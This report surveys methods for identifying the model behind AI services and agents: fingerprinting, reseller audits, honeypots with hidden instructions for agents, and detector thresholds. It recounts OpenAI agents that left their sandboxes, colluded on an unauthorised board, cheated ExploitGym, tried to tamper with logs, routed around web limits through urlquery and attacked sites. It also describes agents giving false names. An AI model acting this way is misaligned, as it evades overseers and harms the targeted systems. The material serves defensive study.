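Some services for agents return only an instruction to use a tool, with no text to analyse. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which it picks. Their test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. It was also less sensitive to system prompts than two tests based on text. When they added a system prompt to an otherwise unchanged model, their test raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials, while the text-based tests did so in 10 and 8. Those trials covered only five small models, so the exact rates are uncertain.

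In Yan and colleagues' method, the suspect is instead an agent that visits the investigator's website. The site asks multiple-choice questions that look like a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When several answers are reasonable, different models prefer different ones. Using ten questions, the method identified the model with 99.0% accuracy among 25 models. In trials with four real agent programs and seven models, it reached 99.7% with 30 answers. Yan and colleagues present this as a risk, since a malicious site could use it to choose an attack suited to the agent's model. If an agent answers no questions, an investigator has only its traces to work from.

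| Method | What the investigator needs | Questions put to the suspect | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, LLMmap | Text replies | 8 | 42 | Over 95% correct |
| Bruckner | One-word replies and control of the settings | Up to 600 | 165 | 7.3% equal error rate |
| Parikh | One-word replies | 40 | 94 | 92.5% correct |
| Li and colleagues, AdaptPrint | A conversation on the service's subject, and access to every candidate | 6 | 27 | 80.6% correct |
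| Wang and colleagues, AgentProv | A service that uses tools, and a trusted copy of the claimed model | 1,000 | 36 | All 630 mismatched pairs detected |
| Yan and colleagues, CAPTA | An agent that visits the investigator's site | 10 | 25 | 99.0% correct |

The methods can't be ranked from these results, because the studies used different models and conditions. When Li and colleagues tested LLMmap on their own 27 candidate models with varied system prompts, its accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 95% in the original study.

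### Exact identity, descent and unknown models

Most of these methods find the closest match on a list, but investigators usually want to know whether the service runs exactly model X, a model descended from X, or none of the models they know. If a gang fine-tunes Llama 3.3 to write scam messages, for example, the resulting model descends from Llama 3.3 but is not identical to it. If the investigator's list includes the original but not the fine-tuned version, a method that must choose from the list may correctly pick Llama, or it may pick an unrelated model that happens to answer similarly.

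What counts as the same model depends on the purpose of the test. *FLIPS* (2026) treats the same weights with a different system prompt or level of quantisation as a separate instance. A customer who paid for the full-precision version may want this distinction, but a developer checking for stolen weights probably doesn't.

Accuracy on a fixed list overstates how well a method will work in practice, where the right model may not be on the list. FLIPS correctly identified 76.6% of instances when all of them were listed, but 65.9% when it also had to recognise unlisted ones. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop when identifying models by how they handled coding tasks, such as whether they checked a change after making it. Accuracy was 91% to 99% with listed models only. With unlisted models included, the average of the success rates on listed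 and unlisted models was about 80%. The method does have a sensible way to report doubt. It can conclude that the evidence supports the service's claim, contradicts it, or is too weak to match any known model.

A test that rejects more unknown models also rejects more known ones. Yan and colleagues removed 5 of their 25 models from the list of known models and used 30 questions. With the threshold set to reject about 1% of known models, their test rejected 80% of the unknown ones. Raising the rejection rate for known models to 10% increased this to 94.5%, but the test then identified only 90% of the known models correctly. Unlisted models are common because anyone can create a new version of an open-weight model in an afternoon.

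If a suspect is an altered copy, naming its parent may be more useful than calling it unknown. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if someone made it by further training or quantising that model, rather than from scratch. General fingerprinting methods often miss this relationship. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22 suspects, and in the top three for 11. AdaptPrint found the parent in 8 of 12 tests, but the tests covered only two lightly fine-tuned models under different settings. Heavier training can erase the resemblance. In Bruckner's survey, a Nemotron model that Nvidia had built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

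*Lineage tests* check whether models share ancestry. They are most reliable when the investigator has the suspect model's weights, for example from a Hugging Face upload. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two sets of weights directly. Even unrelated models develop some of the same structure if their architectures are similar, so the method removes this shared structure and compares what remains. In tests on small networks and GPT-2, it perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 models. The method only works if the two models have compatible architectures.

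Another test that needs access to a model's internals may be especially useful for models whose safeguards have been stripped. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their internal patterns associated with refusing a request. On a scale where 1 means identical, ordinary descendants scored above 0.80 against their parent, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. Descendants stayed above 0.47 even after aggressive attempts to break their safeguards, so training a model not to refuse doesn't necessarily remove evidence of its origin.

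A hostile service will normally reveal only text. *Stemma* (2026) covers the case where the investigator has full access to the possible parent model and uses it to design the questions, but sees only the suspect model's replies. The method assumes that the operator hasn't adapted the service to evade the test.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead uses the order of the parent model's training examples. Later examples leave a stronger trace in a model than earlier ones, and its descendants inherit some of this pattern. The parent's developer can check whether the suspect's behaviour correlates with that order. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation, so the developer can calculate the chance of a false match. One version of the test works on text the suspect has already produced, such as a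 social media bot's posts. Both versions require a record of the training order.

Distillation makes two models behave alike even if they share no weights, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that one descends from the other. Thakur and Khoury's test separated distilled models from true descendants, but a test based on answers may not. The difference is important in a licence dispute but matters less for predicting how a harmful service will respond, since a close imitation may have many of the same weaknesses.

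### Audits of resold services

Resellers have a financial reason to lie about which model they run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without documenting where they get it, often to customers in countries that the developers don't serve. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then used LLMmap to test eight models from each of three popular services, 24 in total.

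Eleven of the 24 services (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on six services they had set up themselves, three of which ran the advertised model. The method wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the model was as advertised and missed 5% of the substitutions. A 3% false-alarm rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average across 24 services running the advertised models, so error alone is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

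Not all of the failures are evidence of a cheap substitute, though. Only four matched another developer's model, while the other seven matched a different model from the same developer. Two of those seven matched a larger model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. Some of these results may be errors or the effect of unusual settings.

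Even a clear mismatch may not identify the substitute. At two services, the model offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, a much smaller gap than such a small model should produce. The services may have run a stronger model that was missing from the reference list. A model can also pass the fingerprint test but perform much worse than the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google.

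Parikh's audit in October 2026 had more reassuring results. Parikh tested 96 versions of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, a more open market where customers can see which company hosts each version, and 92 matched the advertised model. The two audits can't show how common substitution is overall, because both covered selected services and Zhang and colleagues concentrated on undocumented ones.

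The four mismatches show why an investigator should look for an innocent explanation. One service advertised Kimi K2.5 but matched the older Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off step-by-step reasoning in other companies' copies of K2.5, they matched K2 too, so the service was probably running K2.5 with reasoning turned off. Two of the other mismatches remained unresolved.

In the fourth case, a service selling Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and two of three replies gave the model's name as Gemma 4. The billed token counts were stronger evidence, because models divide text into tokens differently and the same message can have a different length in each. The service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, which matches Gemma 4 exactly, whereas Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official Maverick, but did not explain the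 token counts. Within a week of Parikh's report to the provider, OpenRouter no longer listed the service.

### Imitated fingerprints and stronger evidence

A service can also imitate another model's fingerprint. In June 2026, Zhang, Li and Wang showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider could cheaply adapt a weaker model to pass as a stronger one while keeping it useful to customers. A match is therefore less convincing if the operator knew about the test and had something to gain from passing it.

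New questions make imitation harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's choice of tools. The small model passed their test in the 48 situations it had trained on but failed in 12 new ones. An auditor should therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly. A service can still run the advertised model only some of the time. In the same study, substitution went undetected once the genuine model handled 40% to 50% of requests, although the operator then had to pay for the genuine model on those requests.

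Billing records provide separate evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes. They helped in the Maverick case, but a dishonest service that writes its own bills could report false token counts. Extra tokens also don't prove substitution. In Parikh's audit, 19 services charged for more tokens than other hosts of the same model, but 15 of them still matched the advertised model. Those 15 may have added a system prompt, which would explain the extra tokens.

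*Hardware attestation* could provide stronger proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a record of what they loaded there. A customer could check the signature and compare the record with the published model. Cai and colleagues proposed this in earlier work because checks based only on a model's output are unreliable. Parikh discusses that work, as do Zhang and colleagues. The developer of a closed model would have to publish something to compare the record with, but could do so without releasing the weights.

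Like agent credentials, attestation depends on the operator's cooperation. Its absence proves little as long as most honest services don't offer it. An honest reseller might adopt it to win customers, and a hospital could demand it from a supplier, but a criminal running an altered open-weight model has no reason to provide it.

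## Finding unsanctioned agents from the traces they leave

*Passive fingerprinting* means identifying the model behind an agent from the traces it leaves, such as network requests, login attempts and the commands it runs once inside a server. Investigators have only these traces to work from because they can't question an agent that is breaking into their server. The traces also depend on the agent's *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it as an agent. One model can run in many harnesses, so investigators try to identify both.

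Older automated attacks are easier to recognise than attacks by AI agents. Every machine in a botnet follows the same script, so one known pattern can expose them all. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods, write new code during an attack and spread the work over several models and suppliers, so each observer would see only part of the evidence. An attacking agent may also blend in with the legitimate agents already on a company's network.

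### What a website can record

Even an ordinary website collects several kinds of evidence about a visiting agent: how its software sets up an encrypted connection, what its web requests contain, and how it behaves on the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares agents on all three. It tests three open-source web agents with the same underlying model and the same task to isolate the effect of the harness.

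*Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the model instead. It covers 14 models and uses a small script in the site's pages to record what each agent does and when. It leaves each agent out of the training data in turn to test whether the classifier labels that agent as unknown or mistakes it for another.

Both studies observed agents doing harmless tasks, so they are weak evidence about attackers. *Known By Their Actions* also assumes that the site has already identified the visitor as an agent, which is hard if the agent uses an ordinary browser.

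### Decoys that test for a language model

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer or service that attracts intruders and records what they do. It has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to get in is suspect. The remaining problem is to distinguish agents from ordinary attack scripts and human intruders.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoys for finding unsanctioned agents. Reworr and Volkov put vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in several countries and gave some of them names that suggested government defence systems. The servers accepted SSH connections, which administrators use to control computers remotely. Reworr and Volkov hid instructions for language models in the welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. One instruction was to enter a made-up command, "cat8193", before continuing with the task. Another was to name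 the first US president.

An ordinary script can't follow such instructions, but a person can, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the responses. In their own trials, agents built on GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the message and type a reply. Timing alone would not have identified the agents, because most ordinary scripts were just as fast.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and 8 of them, or about one in a million, looked like possible agents. The test can mistake a person for an agent. One attacker followed the hidden instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which suggests a person. The test can also miss agents, because it doesn't count any that ignored the instructions. The decoys attracted only attackers looking for open SSH servers, and the figure is now two years old.

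Current models are much less likely to fall for hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five models attack a decoy whose hidden text asked them to report which model and harness they were. None of the 30 attacks produced the model's true name. In all 21 attacks where the agent had seen no other sign of the laboratory, it recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of them it also described the machine as a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking, but they told their operators about the text. Such a decoy can therefore fail to identify the attacker and also reveal that it is a decoy.

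### Shibboleth traps

Pasquini and colleagues' own method, published in November 2026, makes identifying information part of the price of something the agent wants. They call these decoys *shibboleth traps*, after the biblical story in which the way people pronounced "shibboleth" revealed which side they were on. One trap works like this:

1. The agent finds a server that appears to hold keys and passwords for the computer systems of several electricity substations.
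2. To open a session, the agent has to state which model handles its requests. The server rejects placeholders, badly formed names and the names of retired models.
3. Before releasing the keys, the server asks for several pieces of writing, such as an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
4. The investigator takes the first acceptable name as the model's identity. If there is none, the investigator compares the writing with samples from known models.

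The request for a name looks like a normal technical requirement, and agents usually comply. When the same five models attacked this trap, they gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack.

The agents also often gave false names, though nobody had told them to. In the main tests, 13 of the 15 models used the name of an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. In one attack, an agent running Grok 4.6 tried to open a session 123 times under 69 different names. Taking the first name an agent gave would have identified the right model in 76% of runs. Skipping the names that agents commonly borrow raised this to 89%.

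The writing test counts short sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It averages the results over everything the agent wrote, which produces a profile *f*. Each known model *m* has a profile *T*ₘ, made in the same way from earlier attacks. The test picks the model with the highest value of

cos(*f* − μ, *T*ₘ − μ)

Here μ is the average profile of all samples from known models, and the cosine measures how closely two profiles point in the same direction. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common when they write this kind of document. A defender can add a new model by collecting a few samples from it, without retraining anything.

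This works only if different models respond to the trap with different text. Pasquini and colleagues measure that difference by total variation distance, averaged over pairs of agents. The same measure sets the limit on how well text detectors can perform. Since nobody can calculate the distance exactly, they used Claude Opus 5 to build traps, criticise them and revise them after simulated attacks. They also asked the attacking agents afterwards whether the target had seemed real. A defender could repeat the process as new models come out and older traps become known.

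In the main tests, each agent attacked a decoy with one of seven goals, such as stealing passwords or getting in unnoticed. The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model out of 15. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server holding substation keys | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Desk that approves technical changes | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
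| SSH server | 84% | No writing collected | Not applicable |

The ranges cover tests with familiar agents and tests in which the harness or the goal was new to the classifier. The overall accuracy of 90% to 92% therefore depends mostly on agents giving their own names. The tests also included few leading closed models, because the most capable ones refused to carry out the attacks. They included no privately fine-tuned models.

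Another trap identifies the harness without requesting information from the agent. It imitates a system for updating a group of computers, and its log contains three login credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide secrets before the model sees them, each in its own way. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens certain access tokens to their first six and last four characters, so an agent that tries to log in with a token shortened this way is probably running in Hermes Agent. The trap also delays one reply for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out, and checks whether the harness sends requests together or one at a time.

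This trap identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues wrote the rules before the test, mainly from the harnesses' source code, so they didn't fit the rules to the results. But one harness, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the behavior attributed to it may come from the model. The rules also rely on default settings, which an operator could change.

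### When the agent hides its identity

An operator can tell an agent to lie about what it is. Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a particular false name whenever asked. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by declared name fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers then ignored any declared name for which they had no writing samples, which brought overall accuracy back up to 79%.

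This solution works only because the false names belonged to models outside the researchers' collection. An operator who picked a name from the defender's own list would get past it. The instructions also didn't tell the agents to disguise their style, and an operator could have a second model rewrite the text. The six models also attacked with a single goal. Across all 15 models and seven goals, identification from writing alone was correct in about half of runs or fewer. Defenders would therefore probably identify a careful attacker much less than 90% of the time.

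The commands an agent types may be harder to disguise than its name. Trace, a method Ediga and Chattopadhyay published earlier in 2026, identifies an agent's model family from the commands it types on a honeypot. It was right in 98% of sessions, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that the test covered only seven families, with one model from each, in a single scenario resembling a hacking competition. The shibboleth traps had to distinguish closely related models, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, across many tasks. The two results are therefore not comparable, and nobody knows how well Trace would work on the harder problem.

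Agents can also sometimes recognise a decoy and leave, and *Honeyval* (2026) allows for this in its tests of honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues have so far put their traps on the open internet only on a small scale, but the traps have recorded real attacks there, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests had included neither the model nor the harness, so the name an agent declares can identify a model for which the defender has no samples.

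### OpenAI's agents and the people who tracked them

Some agents leave traces in places that nobody set up to catch them. The largest known case, which came to light in 2026, involved OpenAI's agents.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed test environment. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a message on an unauthorised message board asking for help with an impossible task. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR. The agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

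About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face itself over six days. People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

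The investigators had far better evidence than outsiders normally get. METR (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's premises, where they could read records of what the agents had done. But OpenAI set the period they investigated, 7 to 13 July, and its agents had been active on other websites well before then.

In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki from 24 May to 22 June to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts how volunteers kept finding new sites where the agents had gathered. By the time Fortune published *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026), at least 12 sites besides the wiki were known.

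The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, a Reuters story that drew on six independent investigations, describes the messages as closer to spam than to hacking. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity, using only public information, found about 1,000 more messages on four other services. These searches probably overlap, so their counts can't simply be added.

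#### The urlquery records

The most detailed search came from the research organisation Transluce. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a security service that opens suspicious links in its own browser and publishes a report on each. They found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

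The agents were using urlquery to get round limits on their web access. An agent would write a small program and pack it into a link to httpbin, a testing site that can turn such a link into a web page. When urlquery's browser opened the page, the program ran, fetched data from a third website and copied it somewhere urlquery would record, such as the page's title. The agent then read the data in urlquery's published report. This gave the agent something close to a full browser, but left a public record of what it had done.

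Cable and colleagues linked the scans to the agents on the wiki by comparing targets, methods and timing. Thousands of scans from mid-April onwards used the same technique, and many targeted data sources that also came up on the wiki. The scanning collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki. The earliest clear case was on 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a program into a link. Cable and colleagues are less confident about simpler bursts of requests in November 2025, which may have come from different agents.

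The records also show three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. At the library, the agents tried *SQL injection*, or slipping database commands into an ordinary request. Cable and colleagues directly tie the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI's agents, but not the one on the library. The agents had apparently been looking up ordinary statistics and turned to hacking when other methods failed.

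A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests through it to a US Department of Education website, including a crude and unsuccessful SQL injection. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The tag alone would prove little, since anyone can type those letters, but nearly all the tagged requests were for the data needed to answer one question in a public benchmark for web search, which suggests that someone was training or testing agents on it.

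The evidence was weaker for 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attacks. The requests resembled those of OpenAI's agents in style and timing, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute them to the company.

#### What public records leave out

Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the three hacking attempts in the urlquery records had succeeded. On the day they published their findings, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public data on a health department website in June, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. The two accounts probably concern overlapping events, and both can be right because urlquery also allows private scans and the agents had other routes to the same websites.

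The security company Asymmetric Security then investigated the case for 48 hours using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had reached test versions of websites, including the Australian institute's, though as far as the investigators know, the data there was public anyway. Agents had also probed the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had obtained sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that were later erased or that outsiders can't read.

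Outsiders uncovered much of the activity, often within days and without access to OpenAI's systems. They were lucky in some respects, since the agents posted on a public wiki and used services that publish their records. A hostile operator would try to avoid both. The outsiders could also compare their findings with OpenAI's statements. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights, no developer would have had logs to confirm who the agents belonged to.

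Approval by developer would have made these agents sanctioned, so defenders who watched only for unapproved models might have ignored them.

### An attacker exposed by its own agent

Sometimes an attacker's agent reveals the whole operation by mistake. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who had tried to break into more than 460 targets. The attacker controlled an agent through Telegram, and in response to one command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory. Anyone who found the server could see the target lists, passwords for online services, attack programs and session logs. One of the researchers told IT Brew that the team could read the instructions the attacker had given the models.

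The files showed that the agent was running a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, so Unit 42 didn't need to infer this from the agent's behaviour. They also showed how the agent chose its targets. After failing with one type of software, it looked for another with more installations and found 25,209 Chinese systems running the automation tool n8n. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but its attacks on them failed. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

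Even this unusually rich evidence had gaps, because the attacker had turned off conversation storage in another AI tool and deleted a list of further targets. The attacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the attacks, as OpenAI did when it disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. DeepSeek could not have noticed them if the attacker had run a local copy of the model, which is possible because the company publishes its models' weights.

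### Counting exposed model servers

Investigators can also search for the machines that run models, without waiting for an agent to attack anything. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password, so anyone who finds the server can list and use its models.

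Several organisations have counted such servers. The longest study is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports a scan that the security company Rapid7 ran in November 2026. The blogger insecurestack used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. The security foundation Shadowserver looks for tools rather than models, and its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 programs that let agents carry out attacks. The count of those programs comes from Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026).

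| Scan | What it counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys, over 293 days | Ollama servers seen at least once | 175,108 |
| insecurestack, April 2026 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| Shadowserver, November 2026 | Exposed copies of 15 attack programs | About 4,200 |

The totals for Ollama differ so much partly because many servers appear only briefly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Changes in scanning methods also affect the totals. The same Shodan search had found only 1,139 servers in September 2025, and insecurestack attributes part of the increase to better indexing. Some growth is likely, since Censys found that the total number of exposed AI-related systems increased by 63% in nine months, according to Sabin (2026),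 in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. But the counts can't show how much the number of Ollama servers has grown.

An investigator who finds a server also learns little about what its owner is doing. SentinelLABS found standard instructions for removing a model's safeguards on at least 201 servers, or about 0.1% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only the instructions that servers disclosed. Most of the rest may belong to people who changed a setting without understanding the risk. Similarly, whoever installed an exposed attack program may be a professional security tester.

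The person using the model may not be the server's owner. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied, or 55%. On 1,817 of them, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. An investigator who traces a scam to one of these servers may therefore have found another victim. The owner can also be hard to contact, since SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers it studied.

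### Models that touch nothing monitored

A scan can't find an Ollama server with its default setting, because the server doesn't answer requests from outside. It also can't find a model behind a properly configured firewall. The published counts therefore leave out anyone who keeps a model private, whether to protect patient records or to hide a crime.

An agent on a private machine still leaves traces if it attacks other systems, but a honeypot records them only if the agent happens to choose it. If a share *p* of possible targets are decoys and an agent picks *n* targets at random, the chance that it meets at least one decoy is

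1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that one system in 10,000 is a honeypot, or decoy. An agent that attacked all 25,209 of the n8n systems in Unit 42's case would have a 92% chance of hitting at least one honeypot. An agent that probed only 40, as the real one did, would have a chance of about 0.4%. Honeypots are therefore much better at detecting indiscriminate attacks than selective ones. An attack on a single chosen company may never touch a honeypot, and the only traces may be in the company's own logs.

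Some harmful uses involve no attack on a computer. A fraudster can use a downloaded model to write scam messages on an offline laptop, so nothing reaches a website, a honeypot or a scanner. Once the fraudster sends the messages, investigators can study their wording and trace the accounts that sent them, but they will have no direct record of the model's use unless they find the laptop.

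## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false accusations

Investigators who have only a fraudster's messages must pick them out from many more innocent ones. How far they can trust an alarm depends on how good the test is and on the base rate, which is how common real targets are.

### How the base rate changes an alarm's meaning

Suppose a platform screens one million texts for machine-written scams. Its detector flags 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The numbers are invented:

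| | If 2% are scams | If 0.1% are scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 18,000 of 20,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Innocent texts flagged | 9,800 of 980,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 65% | 8% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, false alarms outnumber correct ones by 11 to 1.

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common AI writing is, as well as on the detector's error rates. People often overlook this and assume that a 1% false positive rate makes an alarm 99% certain, a mistake that *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes as pervasive in education. The paper applies the same error rates to 1,000 student papers. If AI wrote 300 of them, 97.5% of the alarms are right, but if it wrote 10, only 47.6% are.

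For 95% of its alarms to be right, the platform can accept one false alarm for every 19 correct ones. With 900 correct alarms, that allows about 47 false ones among 999,000 innocent texts, a false positive rate of about 1 in 21,000. In general, the highest acceptable rate is

false positive rate = true positive rate × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *b* is the base rate and *p* is the share of alarms that should be right. The detector would have to make about 210 times fewer false alarms without missing any more scams.

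Tests of online services have the same problem. Bruckner's one-word questions had false positive and false negative rates of 7.3% each. If 50 of 1,000 services run a different model from the one they advertise, the test would correctly flag about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950, so only 40% of the alarms would be right.

Bassett and colleagues argue that nobody can know the base rate in practice, so nobody can know what an alarm means. This is too strong, because the number of alarms gives some indication. If the detector flags a share *r* of all texts, the base rate is roughly

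(*r* − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the first case, the detector flags 2.78% of the texts, which gives the correct base rate of 2%. In the second, it flags 1.089%. But if its false positive rate were really 1.089% instead of 1%, it would flag the same share of texts even if none were scams. The estimate is therefore least reliable when targets are rare, which is when the platform most needs it.

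Evasion also makes alarms less reliable. If scammers disguise their texts well enough to halve the detection rate, the share of correct alarms in the first case falls from 65% to 48%, because the number of false alarms stays the same.

### Matching the threshold to the action

A false alarm does little harm if it only makes someone look at an account again, but much more if it leads a hosting company to shut down a business's server. Suppose shutting down an innocent operator's server does 19 times as much harm as shutting down a guilty operator's server prevents. A shutdown is then worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 95% chance of being right.

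The next table applies the formula to four actions, still assuming that the detector catches 90% of targets. The second column is a judgement about how much certainty each action requires:

| Action | Share of alarms that should be right | Highest false positive rate if 2% are targets | Highest false positive rate if 0.1% are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the case again | 10% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 120 |
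| Ask the operator to explain | 50% | 1 in 54 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Suspend an account | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Take down a service | 99% | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 110,000 |

The real limits are stricter, because raising a detector's threshold also makes it miss more targets. A platform can use a low threshold to choose cases for review and a higher one for contacting operators. But hardly any test has a proven false positive rate as low as 1 in 110,000, so a takedown should normally require additional evidence.

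Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a "policy cap", the largest share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, and then adjust the detector's threshold to stay within it (Chicago Booth, *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*). This also allows a fair comparison of detectors whose scores use different scales. They found that at a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the machine-written text.

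A policy cap limits the share of innocent people who are flagged, not the share of alarms that are wrong. If 0.1% of a platform's texts were scams, only 15% of its alarms would be right under a 0.5% cap. A cap that suits a university course may therefore be far too loose for a social network.

Some detector companies already set cautious thresholds. Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism and AI use, hides AI scores between 1% and 19% because of the risk of false positives. It accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. But its customers can set their own rules, and Bassett and colleagues cite a college that investigates any paper scoring 25% or more.

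### When a second test helps

Running a second test on the flagged cases can help a lot if the two tests make different mistakes. In the example with 0.1% scams, a second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag 810 of the 900 scams and only about 100 of the 9,990 innocent texts. The share of correct alarms would rise from 8% to 89%, but the platform would miss 190 scams instead of 100.

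Real detectors often make the same mistakes. Suppose both detectors react to formal, repetitive prose, so the second flags half of the innocent texts the first flagged, along with 95% of the scams. The share of correct alarms would then rise only to 15%. The benefit of a second test depends on how often it flags innocent texts that the first has already flagged, which a published false positive rate doesn't measure.

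Bassett and colleagues compare using several detectors to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. The comparison is unfair to the best detectors, which do distinguish human from machine writing, but it is a reasonable warning against treating the results of three similar detectors as three independent pieces of evidence.

A different kind of evidence is more useful. For the 1,000 services, a second test with a 7.3% error rate, independent of the first test's errors, would leave about 43 correct alarms and 5 false ones. Asking the same questions again wouldn't remove a false alarm caused by an honest service's unusual settings. The service that offered Kimi K2.5 in Parikh's audit, probably with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, would have matched the older model every time. Billing records or a conversation with the provider could supply evidence that the service's answers can't.

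### Who gets wrongly flagged

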